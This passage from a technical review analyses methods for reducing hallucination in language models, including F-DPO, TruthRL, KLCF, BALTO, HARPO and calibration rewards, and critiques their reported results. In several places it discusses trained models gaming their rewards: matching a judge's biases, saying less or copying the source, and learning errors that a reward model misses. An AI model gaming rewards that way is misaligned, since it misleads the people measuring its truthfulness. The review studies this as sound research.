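| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.0003 | 0.007 | 0.50 |

At the start of training, m is zero, and even a very large λ can only double the push, from 0.50 to 1. By contrast, a weight of 100 on a separate loss would multiply that loss's gradient by 100. A large λ matters mainly later in training, when it keeps the push from shrinking as m grows. When m reaches 20, the push has dropped to 0.12 with λ = 0 but has hardly changed with λ = 100.

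When λ is much larger than m, the loss on a mixed pair is close to β(λ − m). Here λ is a constant, so raising it further barely changes the gradient. The gradients at λ = 50 and λ = 100 differ by less than 1% at first and by about 5% at m = 20. Unless training drives m well above 20, the two settings should give nearly the same model.

Chaduvula and colleagues tried nine values of λ from 0 to 100. They report steady improvement across a wide range and diminishing returns above 100, although 100 was the largest value they tried. If β was 0.1, returns should have started diminishing at about 50. They also report that a larger λ consistently increased the "reward margin", which is the gap multiplied by β. The loss trains for a larger margin, so this increase is weak evidence of greater factuality.

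A value of λ means little without β, because the initial push depends only on their product. With β = 0.01, λ = 100 would give an initial push of 0.73, while with β = 0.5, λ = 20 would give 0.99995. Amini and colleagues define their offset on the scale of the reward, after multiplication by β, so if β is 0.1, λ = 100 corresponds to an offset of 10 in their formula. This 100 is even less comparable to the λ = 0.1 that Xu and colleagues chose for PRISM, which multiplies a penalty on individual tokens.

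### No balance point

In the weighted sums of earlier sections, λ determined where the two losses balanced. In F-DPO, a mixed pair has no balance point. After the swap, the true response is always the chosen one, so the loss keeps falling as m grows, whatever λ is. The gap stops widening only when training ends or other examples compete with the pair.

λ acts as a weight when mixed pairs compete with ordinary pairs, whose two answers have equal labels. Ordinary pairs have no margin, so their push on the model fades at the usual rate as the gap grows. At λ = 100, a mixed pair starts with twice the push of an ordinary pair. Its push is about 8 times as strong once both have reached a gap of 20, and about 150 times as strong at a gap of 50. Training therefore increasingly favors changes that widen the gap on mixed pairs, even if they narrow it on ordinary ones. The overridden preferences may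 concern style or helpfulness, and Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that a very large λ could suppress them.

A gap of 100 means multiplying the ratio of two probabilities by about 10^43, but the logarithms add up over all the tokens in a response, so the change per token can be small. If both responses have 200 tokens, the model can reach this gap by raising the probability of each chosen token by 28% and lowering that of each rejected token by 22%. With a one-word answer such as "Canberra", the model could reach it only by making the alternative practically impossible.

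Some researchers consider a growing gap a problem in itself. *Suan* (2026) describes identity preference optimization, a variant of DPO that stops the gap from growing without bound, to reduce overfitting to the preference data. A large λ instead widens the gap, which makes wrong labels more harmful. If GPT-4o-mini labels a true response as hallucinated, F-DPO may push the model away from that response at nearly full strength throughout training.

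### Results on seven models

Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven models with λ = 100 and had GPT-4o-mini score their responses from 0 to 10 for factuality. They counted any response scoring below 5 as a hallucination. The table gives hallucination rates in percent on prompts held out from the training data and on AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general instructions.

| | Held out: base | Held out: DPO | Held out: F-DPO | AlpacaEval: base | AlpacaEval: DPO | AlpacaEval: F-DPO |
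|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |

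On the held-out prompts, ordinary DPO made five of the seven models hallucinate more than before, which supports the claim that preference data can reward confident errors. F-DPO gave a lower hallucination rate than DPO on all seven. Across three training runs of Llama 3.2-1B with different random seeds, the rate averaged 41.3% for DPO and 29.2% for F-DPO, with standard errors below one percentage point, so chance does not explain the difference on that model.

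The abstract also claims a consistent improvement over the base models, but Gemma 2-2B got worse. Its hallucination rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6%, and its average factuality score fell from 7.50 to 7.30. Gemma 2-9B improved only slightly. The held-out rates are all multiples of 0.2 points, which is consistent with 500 test prompts. If there were 500, Gemma 2-9B gave two fewer hallucinated responses than its base model, and Gemma 2-2B gave nine more.

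The gains are much smaller on AlpacaEval, where F-DPO lowered the hallucination rate in four models and raised it in three. Most base models had little room to improve there. But the rate for Qwen3-8B, whose fivefold reduction on the held-out prompts is the headline result, rose from 1.7% to 3.0%, or about ten more hallucinated responses. The increase is small, but it gives no sign that the model's large improvement carries over to other instructions.

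### Separating the swap from the margin

F-DPO changes both the data and the loss, and an ablation on five models tests each change alone. The hallucination rates below, in percent, come from the project page for *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026).

| | DPO | Swap only | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
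| Qwen3-8B | 30.2 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.8 | 17.6 | 15.0 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3-8B | 29.0 | 26.0 | 23.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 9.2 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 6.8 |

The fairest test of λ compares "swap only", where λ is zero, with "both", where it is 100. In that comparison, the margin lowered the hallucination rate by 2.8 to 19.6 points on four models and had no effect on Gemma 2-9B. Correcting the order of the pairs alone also helped every model, and it needs no new loss or λ to tune.

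The "margin only" column is harder to interpret. When the chosen response is false and the rejected one is true, Δh is −1, so the formula adds λ to the gap instead of subtracting it. At λ = 100, the initial push on such a pair is 0.00005. If the code follows the formula, the margin also causes wrongly ordered pairs to have almost no effect on training, which would explain why it works well without the swap. The column may also contain a copying error, because its results for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B are identical on all three measures reported on the project page.

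Another experiment removed the 10,000 pairs in which both responses are false. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that keeping these pairs gives better results, citing Qwen2.5-14B, whose hallucination rate was 0.8% with them and 2.4% without them. But removing the pairs lowered the hallucination rate of Qwen2-7B from 8.2% to 6.2% and that of Gemma 2-9B from 6.8% to 6.2%, and it raised the average factuality score of four of the five models. A developer probably loses little by leaving these pairs out.

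### TruthfulQA

Chaduvula and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-14B on 500 TruthfulQA questions. BLEU and ROUGE measure how much the wording of the model's written answers overlaps with that of reference answers. All scores are percentages.

| | MC1 | MC2 | BLEU | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.0 | 35.7 | 10.6 | 31.5 |
| SFT | 37.1 | 28.6 | 14.2 | 36.3 |
| SFT on factual responses | 39.3 | 29.6 | 15.5 | 38.3 |
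| DPO | 47.2 | 36.2 | 10.5 | 31.8 |
| F-DPO | 58.5 | 53.1 | 9.9 | 30.6 |
| Factual SFT, then F-DPO | 56.1 | 51.5 | 10.2 | 31.8 |

F-DPO has the highest MC1 and MC2 scores by a wide margin. SFT lowered both scores, even when all the responses were factual. This is consistent with Gekhman and colleagues and Lin and colleagues, who found that training on correct answers can do harm. Applying F-DPO after factual SFT raised both scores above their pre-SFT levels.

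However, F-DPO trains the model to widen the gap between true and false answers, which is close to what MC1 and MC2 measure, so the gain may not carry over to the answers the model writes. After F-DPO, the written answers overlap slightly less with the references. Chaduvula and colleagues plausibly attribute this to shorter and more cautious responses, but word overlap is a poor measure of truth, and they do not report a truthfulness grade for the written answers. Cues in the wording of the options may also have contributed to the multiple-choice gain.

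The reported scores have two oddities. MC1 and MC3, a third multiple-choice score, are identical in every row, even though they are calculated by different rules. An MC1 score on 500 questions should also be a multiple of 0.2 points, but several are not. For example, 58.5% would mean 292.5 correct answers. Averaging over several runs could produce such numbers, but Chaduvula and colleagues do not mention doing so here. These oddities make an independent replication more useful than usual.

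### Helpfulness

A model can avoid falsehoods by becoming less useful, so GPT-4o-mini also scored the responses for helpfulness. On the held-out prompts, the scores rose for all seven models, and Llama 3-8B's share of inadequate responses fell from 21.6% to 7.6%. On AlpacaEval, six models stayed within 0.15 points of their DPO score or improved. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 8.21 to 8.00, and its share of inadequate responses rose from 3% to 6%.

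Neither test of Qwen3-8B shows a trade-off between helpfulness and factuality. On the held-out prompts, the model hallucinated less and its helpfulness rose from 5.92 to 7.07, while on AlpacaEval it hallucinated more and its helpfulness fell. Chaduvula and colleagues describe the fall on AlpacaEval as a local trade-off and note that Qwen3-8B had the largest reduction in hallucinations, but that reduction was measured on the held-out prompts.

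### One judge for training and testing

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results. If it labels some false claims as true, F-DPO trains the model to make such claims, and the same judge then scores them as true. Using the same judge at both stages also rewards the model for matching any other biases in the judge's ratings.

Some of those preferences have little to do with truth. The labelling instructions tell the judge to mark a response as hallucinated if it is vague, incomplete or unverifiable, so an honest but hedged answer can become the rejected response. When scoring, the judge treats refusals of harmful requests as factual. When a user asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, the DPO model went along with the request and scored 1 for factuality, while the F-DPO model refused and scored 9. Some of the fall in the hallucination rate may therefore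 reflect more frequent refusals of harmful requests, but Chaduvula and colleagues do not report how much.

An answer rewritten to include a synthetic error stays fluent and confident, so the model being trained cannot tell it from the original by tone and has to rely on something closer to the content. But a language model's rewrites may contain patterns that natural mistakes do not, and the model being trained could learn those. The held-out scores are some protection against this because they cover responses that the trained models wrote themselves.

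Chaduvula and colleagues compared their judge's scores with human ratings on a sample of responses and found a correlation of 0.8. This shows that the judge broadly agrees with people about which responses are more factual. It doesn't show that the improvement from F-DPO is as large as reported, because a judge that overrated only the style F-DPO teaches could still correlate highly with human ratings overall.

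Tian and colleagues had a similar problem, because FActScore both ranked their training pairs and measured their results, so they had people check the improvement. For Llama 1, human raters found that the share of correct claims in biographies rose from 58.2% after SFT to 84.6% after FactTune, about the same gain as FActScore showed. On medical questions, the raters found a gain of 17.6 points, while FActScore showed 27.2. The improvement was real on both tasks, but FActScore overstated it by about half on the medical questions. F-DPO has had no such check, so it probably does reduce hallucinations, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

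### What the tests leave out

None of the experiments measures the accuracy of the models' written answers. A test of short factual questions that counts wrong answers and abstentions separately would show whether F-DPO helps a model give more right answers or only makes it claim less. The average factuality score cannot distinguish these outcomes, because a response with one true claim can score as well as one with twenty. Counting correct and wrong claims, as Tian and colleagues did, would also have shown which outcome occurred.

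Chaduvula and colleagues also report no results on general ability, whether from broad exams such as MMLU or from tests of mathematics or programming. The helpfulness scores are a partial substitute, but a judge may miss a wrong final answer in a fluent solution to a mathematics problem. Nor do Chaduvula and colleagues measure how often the models refuse harmless requests, which matters because the method's judge gives high scores to refusals.

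## Penalties for wrong answers, in short and long responses

With short factual questions, a grader can mark each response as right, wrong or an abstention, a measurement the F-DPO tests lacked. In RL, the reward can then be 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −c for a wrong answer. The penalty c has the same role as λ. At c = 0, only right answers affect the reward. As c increases, the model should give up more right answers to avoid wrong ones.

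### When a guess is worth the risk

Suppose the model's best answer to a question has a probability p of being right. Answering earns 1 with probability p and −c with probability 1 − p, so the expected reward is p − c(1 − p). Abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore the better choice when

p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 0 with no penalty, 0.5 with c = 1, 0.75 with c = 3 and 0.9 with c = 9.

Now suppose a test has 100 questions. The model has a 0.9 chance of being right on 50 of them, 0.4 on another 30 and 0.1 on the last 20. If it follows the rule, it can expect these results:

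| Penalty c | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59 | 41 | 0 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 57 | 23 | 20 | 71% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 90% |

Accuracy falls from 59% to 45%, although the model's knowledge is unchanged, because it stops making guesses, some of which would have been right. Each further reduction in errors also loses more right answers. Raising c from 0 to 0.5 removes 18 wrong answers and 2 right ones, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 removes another 18 wrong answers but 12 right ones. Nothing changes between c = 0.67 and c = 9, because there are no questions on which the model's chance of being right is between 0.4 and 0.9. Above c = 9, the model abstains on everything.

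The penalty helps only if the model can distinguish the three groups. If it could use only its overall success rate of 59%, it would answer every question when c was below 1.44 and none when c was above 1.44.

### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues set c to 1 in their method, TruthRL, which uses GRPO. The model doesn't have to state p, because GRPO compares each sampled response's reward with the average reward for the same question. If eight responses include two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, the average is −0.25. Training then makes the right answers much more likely, the abstentions slightly more likely and the wrong answers less likely. If right answers outnumbered wrong ones, the average would be positive and abstaining would become less likely.

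The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. One baseline, R-Tuning, is SFT with "I don't know" as the reference answer to any question the model got wrong in all 256 attempts. The most informative baseline is RL with a binary reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so the penalty for abstaining is the same as for an error. The table shows Llama's results as percentages of all questions, averaged over the four sets. The abstention figures are 100 minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

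| | No documents: right | Wrong | Abstained | With documents: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| SFT | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| RL, binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| RL, three-valued reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

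The binary reward produced the most right answers and almost no abstentions. Compared with it, the three-valued reward reduced wrong answers by 43 points without documents and 29 points with them, but lowered Llama's accuracy by 5.7 and 7.8 points. Qwen's accuracy was about 10 points lower in both settings. Wei and colleagues emphasise the comparison with the model before training, which makes the method look better because Llama's accuracy with documents rose from 37.7% to 44.4%. But a developer who is going to run RL anyway could get 52.2% with the binary reward.

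Most of the lost accuracy seems to come from withheld guesses. With documents, the three-valued reward led to 7.8 points fewer right answers and 28.9 points fewer wrong ones than the binary reward. If the model withheld all of these answers, about 21% of them would have been right, well below the 50% threshold. This is only a rough check, because the two models come from separate training runs. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the three-valued model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the binary model answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

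The model did not lose skills elsewhere either. Its accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, was 83.0% before training and 84.6% after. Accuracy fell to 2.4% with R-Tuning, which trained the model to abstain on 91.3% of the problems, and to 16.3% with SFT on the reference answers alone.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which amounts to a test of different weights. If abstaining earns a and c is 1, the threshold becomes (1 + a)/2. These are the results for Llama on CRAG with documents:

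| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The pattern matches the 100-question example. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1. Raising it further to 0.75 reduced wrong answers by only another 3.6 points and right answers by another 6.1.

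Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gives the highest truthfulness score, which is right answers minus wrong ones. But training with this reward optimises for exactly that score. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score 51.6 and the model trained with a reward of 0 would score 49.2. The best reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which experiments on the model can't measure.

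When Wei and colleagues tried a more elaborate reward, which gave a full point for abstaining on questions that the starting model had never answered correctly, the average truthfulness score fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that a fixed list of unknown questions goes out of date as the model learns.

### Why tests of accuracy reward guessing

With the binary reward, abstention disappeared within one training run. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests create the same incentive across the whole field. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for an error or an abstention, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, and even a wild guess has a better expected score than "I don't know". Developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by such scores, so a change that reduces hallucinations but lowers accuracy looks like a step backwards.

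Of the ten widely used benchmarks they surveyed, nine gave no credit for abstaining, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the programming test SWE-bench. The exception, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that an abstention may score lower than a fair answer with some false content. They conclude that more hallucination tests won't solve the problem as long as the main tests reward guessing.

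To show the effect, they tried a simple safeguard on four frontier models from 2025. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The figures below, as percentages of the 4,326 questions, are derived from their published scores with and without a penalty.

| | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
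| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed between 10 and 32 points of wrong answers, but it made every model look worse on accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. The model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. When there was no penalty, they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Under open rubrics, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried, which would give developers a reason to adopt it.

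Kalai and colleagues argue that greater accuracy alone won't eliminate hallucinations, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, so accuracy can't reach 100%. A model can still avoid errors on those questions by abstaining. They acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want the model to be, so a test that states a confidence threshold is less like ordinary use. A model could learn to follow a stated threshold but keep guessing when the user gives none.

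A stronger objection is that, in their own results, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 without the safeguard, even though the question stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by refusing to answer anything. Stating the penalty is not enough if a model overestimates its chance of being right. Years of accuracy-based testing may have caused that overconfidence, as the argument implies, but changing the tests would not remove it without further training. Some RL methods train models directly to reduce overconfidence by rewarding them for stating how confident they are.

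### Error rates of frontier models in 2026

At least one prominent benchmark, AA-Omniscience from Artificial Analysis, now penalises wrong answers. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to c = 1. The results for several models from the past year show how far accuracy and this score can diverge. Accuracy minus the score gives the percentage of wrong answers.

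| | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 41% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 43 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the best penalised score of its time, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Its successor was correct about as often, at 55% in Artificial Analysis' listing, but gave roughly half as many wrong answers. This is strong evidence that a developer can cut errors sharply with almost no loss of accuracy, although Google may have changed much more than a penalty between the two versions. In Artificial Analysis' results from April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy but only the third-best penalised score, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

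By about September, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first, with a score of 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 just behind. Claude Fable 5.1 still gave wrong answers to nearly three-quarters of the questions it did not get right.

On the latest version of the test, the best Gemini 4 models give wrong answers to 4% of the questions they don't get right, which is less than 4% of all questions. Artificial Analysis reports 79% accuracy for Claude Fable 5.2, which shows only that it answers at most 21% of all questions wrongly.

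### Saying less in long answers

A long answer usually contains both true and false claims. A model can easily raise its precision, the share of its claims that are true, by leaving out doubtful claims without expressing any uncertainty. Suppose it could state ten facts about a person, four with a 0.95 chance of being right and six with a 0.60 chance. If it states all ten, its expected precision is 0.74. If it states only the four likeliest, its expected precision rises to 0.95, so a reward for precision alone favours the shorter answer, even though it leaves out 3.6 true facts on average.

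Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, counter this with a reward for recall, the share of relevant facts that the answer includes. Their method, KLCF, starts from the objective

share of checklist facts recalled + λ · average truthfulness of the claims

The checklist for each question comes from eight answers sampled from the starting model. Every claim in them is checked against Wikipedia, and the important claims that Wikipedia supports go on the checklist, so it contains only facts that the model can already state. A small reward model, trained on supported and refuted claims, scores the truthfulness of everything in a new answer, including claims outside the checklist. Computing the reward during RL requires no searches, so it is much faster than computing FActScore.

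If the ten facts in the example are also the checklist, the short answer scores 0.38 + 0.95λ and the full one scores 0.74 + 0.74λ. The full answer is better when λ is below 1.71. An answer with only some of the six doubtful facts is never the best, so as λ rises past 1.71, the best answer jumps from ten claims to four. A dent in the trade-off curve causes the same kind of jump.

KLCF divides a total weight of 1 among recall, average truthfulness and precision on the checklist (of the checklist facts an answer addresses, the share it gets right). It also adds smaller rewards for general quality and format, and a penalty for excessive length. The table shows the effect of different weights on Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki and Factory are sets of prompts for long factual answers. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

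| Weights: recall, checklist precision, truthfulness | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | Factory recall | Factory precision | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.1 | 43.5 | 23.9 | 31.4 | |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 67.8 | 42.4 | 24.3 | 26.6 | 81.5 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 69.5 | 49.0 | 27.3 | 25.8 | 79.3 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 69.2 | 51.2 | 28.1 | 32.3 | 70.3 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 68.1 | 55.2 | 29.6 | 35.0 | 65.5 |
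| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 43.4 | 67.9 | 24.1 | 43.5 | 22.9 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 36.9 | 72.4 | 24.3 | 49.2 | 15.3 |

In the KLCF paper's sweep, recall stayed above its starting level on both sets up to a truthfulness weight of one half, and on Factory it kept rising. LongWiki recall collapsed only in the last two rows, where the recall term is absent. These results seem more encouraging than the steady trade-off the paper describes, in which more weight on truthfulness raises precision and lowers recall. The important choice seems to be whether to reward recall at all. The sweep does not include a small recall weight, such as 0.1, which would show how much is necessary.

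The win rate falls steadily as the truthfulness weight rises. The judge may have favoured longer answers whether or not they were true, since the model with no truthfulness reward had the highest win rate. The judge still preferred answers from the model with the chosen weights, in the fourth row of settings, to those of the starting model.

Training on FActScore alone led the model to adopt the "say less" strategy. Starting from an SFT version of the 14B model, this reward raised LongWiki precision from 53.2% to 64.7%, while recall fell from 50.3% to 47.2%. On LongFact, a third set of prompts, the judge preferred the new answers only 29.6% of the time. Adding a reward for the number of claims brought recall to 61.6% and the LongFact win rate to 70.3%, with precision at 56.8%. KLCF beat this combined reward on all three measures, with recall of 66.3%, precision of 59.7% and a win rate of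 79.3%. A simple count of claims recovers most of the lost detail, but it could also encourage padding, which a checklist of important facts should discourage.

KLCF raised the FActScore of the untuned 14B model from 46.8% to 61.2%, with similar gains for the 7B and 32B versions. It is limited to teaching the model to express facts it has already learned. A fact cannot enter the checklist if none of the starting model's eight attempts includes it.

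### Penalising only the wrong words

Another reason for short, cautious answers is that RL usually gives one reward to a whole response. If a long financial summary contains one wrong figure, a low reward makes every word in it less likely, including the correct ones. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study of Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions with supporting documents. Erroneous tokens made up only 2.77% of a response on average, but 94.7% of groups of eight responses included at least one with an error.

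BALTO uses another language model to extract factual claims, check them against the document and find the words responsible for each error. If a response says that revenue fell by 11.4% and the document gives a different figure, only "11.4%" counts as wrong. Each erroneous token gets a training signal of −1, and each token in a supported claim gets

number of erroneous tokens / number of supported tokens

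All other tokens get 0. In a response with 6 erroneous tokens and 60 supported ones, each erroneous token therefore gets −1 and each supported token gets +0.1. The signals add up to zero, so the response as a whole doesn't obviously become more or less likely. A response without errors gets no signal, which removes the incentive to pad it with safe facts. PRISM also penalised individual tokens, but in fixed reference answers, whereas BALTO works on the model's own responses.

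The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. "Faithful" is the percentage of responses with no unsupported claim. "Informative" is a score for keeping enough of the information in the untrained model's answer, which counts as 100. RAGTruth is a set of tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions about them.

| | RAGTruth: faithful | Informative | FinLLM-Eval: faithful | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
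| Before training | 40.4 | 100 | 34.6 | 100 |
| One reward: any error or none | 89.8 | 55.6 | 90.2 | 39.1 |
| One reward: share of correct claims | 92.0 | 73.8 | 91.7 | 51.1 |
| FSPO (adjusts the reward token by token) | 73.1 | 84.9 | 59.4 | 82.0 |
| BALTO | 98.4 | 71.1 | 92.5 | 57.9 |

BALTO was the most faithful method in every test, but it did not stop the model from saying less. On FinLLM-Eval, the informativeness score fell by 42 points. Errors had made up less than 3% of the text, so most of the missing information was probably correct. The BALTO paper also multiplies the faithfulness and informativeness scores, and by this measure the 8-billion-parameter model improved on both sets. The 4-billion-parameter model scored lower than it had before training, falling from 62.2 to 53.3 on RAGTruth and from 57.1 to 37.3 on FinLLM-Eval, though BALTO still beat the other training methods at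 that size.

The positive signal on supported tokens acts much like a weight, and the ablations show what it does. These are the results on FinLLM-Eval with Qwen3-8B:

| Signal on supported tokens | Faithful | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 36.1 |
| Half of BALTO's | 87.5 | 43.4 |
| BALTO's | 92.5 | 57.9 |
| Twice BALTO's | 90.2 | 54.1 |
| Always 1 | 49.6 | 77.4 |

Without the positive signal, the model became less informative and less faithful. A fixed reward of 1 for every supported token kept much more information but left errors in half of the responses. Applying the penalty to the whole of a false claim reduced faithfulness to 82.4% and informativeness to 46.8.

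These precise penalties depend on accurate labels. Penalizing supported tokens did more harm than missing errors. The combined score fell from 53.6 to 48.7 when the researchers deliberately hid 20% of the erroneous tokens from the penalty, and to 33.2 when they labelled 20% of the supported tokens as errors. In a human check of 90 samples, about 81% of the claims that the checking model labelled false were false, so it does wrongly flag some claims.

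The same checker also appears to have supplied both the training signal and the faithfulness scores, but other evidence supports part of the result. On ConFiQA, whose documents contain counterfactual statements, accuracy was scored by a fixed matching rule and rose from 70.6% to 80.2% for the larger model and from 36.8% to 38.6% for the smaller. A separate judge usually preferred BALTO's responses to those of the other RL methods. The exception was the smaller model on FinLLM-Eval, where the judge preferred the responses trained with the reward for the share of correct claims in 57.7% of comparisons.

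### Copying the source, and rewards for good writing

When a task supplies a document, the model can also avoid errors by copying from it. A summary that repeats three sentences from the source word for word is perfectly faithful but may be nearly useless. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a faithfulness reward of 1 to any response in which its reward model detects no unsupported text, so a copied response would earn the full reward. A response with unsupported text gets a negative reward equal in size to the share of its length that is unsupported.

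HARPO therefore adds a reward for good writing, which compares the response with a reference answer on qualities such as relevance, conciseness and creativity that copying would not satisfy. But when the two rewards are averaged, good writing can almost make up for unsupported claims. Suppose one response is lively but 2% unsupported, and another is faithful but dull. If their writing scores are 1 and 0, the lively response averages (−0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.49 and the dull one (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50. The averages would still be close if the writing scores were slightly less extreme.

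To close this loophole, HARPO counts the writing reward only if the reward model detects nothing unsupported. The lively response then gets −0.02, while the faithful one gets 1 plus its writing score. Good writing can no longer offset an error, whatever the weights. Training also begins with mostly creative-writing tasks and gradually shifts to tasks that require faithfulness.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. The hallucination rates are the percentages of responses that contain unsupported text, measured on 831 documents to summarise and 2,556 questions to answer from documents. The writing and general scores come from Arena-Hard, in which a judge compares responses.

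| | Hallucination rate, summaries | Hallucination rate, questions | Creative writing | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.34 | 3.29 | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Faithfulness reward only | 0.72 | 0.98 | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing reward only | 24.31 | 2.66 | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of both | 3.73 | 0.90 | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08 | 1.02 | 27.54 | 12.35 |

Training on either reward alone improved what that reward targeted but made something else worse. The model trained only for faithfulness soon settled into shorter responses, and its writing got worse. The model trained only for writing produced longer and longer responses, and its hallucination rate on summaries more than tripled. HARPO improved all four measures over the starting model. Compared with the plain average, it made far fewer errors in summaries and had twice the general score, but did slightly worse on the other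 two measures. Its creative improvement was also much smaller than that from the writing reward alone.

The conditional reward may not explain HARPO's low hallucination rate. When Yu and colleagues kept this reward but mixed the tasks at random throughout training, the hallucination rate on summaries was 4.09% and the writing score was 23.65, both slightly worse than with the plain average. Reversing the task order, so that training ended with creative writing, gave a hallucination rate of 9.64% and a writing score of 34.30. Task order therefore had a large effect, and training on faithfulness last may explain most of HARPO's low hallucination rate.

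Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once and measured hallucination rates with the same reward model that guided training. On human-labelled test data, that model detected 71.6% of the responses with unsupported text. HARPO's policy could have learned to make the kinds of errors the reward model misses, so the true rate on summaries is probably higher than the measured 1.08%.

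## Rewards for being right and for knowing how sure to be

When errors cost points, an unsure model has to choose between guessing and abstaining. It could instead give its best answer and state how likely that answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use RL to train models to do this. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons about a question, gives an answer, lists possible weaknesses in its solution and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. It then earns

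reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared error is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. A model that answers "Canberra" with 90% confidence earns 0.99. If it answers "Sydney", it earns −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.04 at 20%.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule compares a stated probability with what actually happened. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Suppose that an answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

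p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right.

Some natural-looking penalties fail this test, such as the plain distance between q and the outcome. If p is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42, while stating 1 gives 0.30, so training would teach the model to claim certainty. Ma and colleagues use this kind of distance but measure it from a blend of the answer's own correctness and the share of right answers among all the samples for that question. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that this is still not a proper scoring rule. With an equal blend, a model whose samples are right 70% of the time would do best by stating 85%.

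### Why the likeliest answer earns the most

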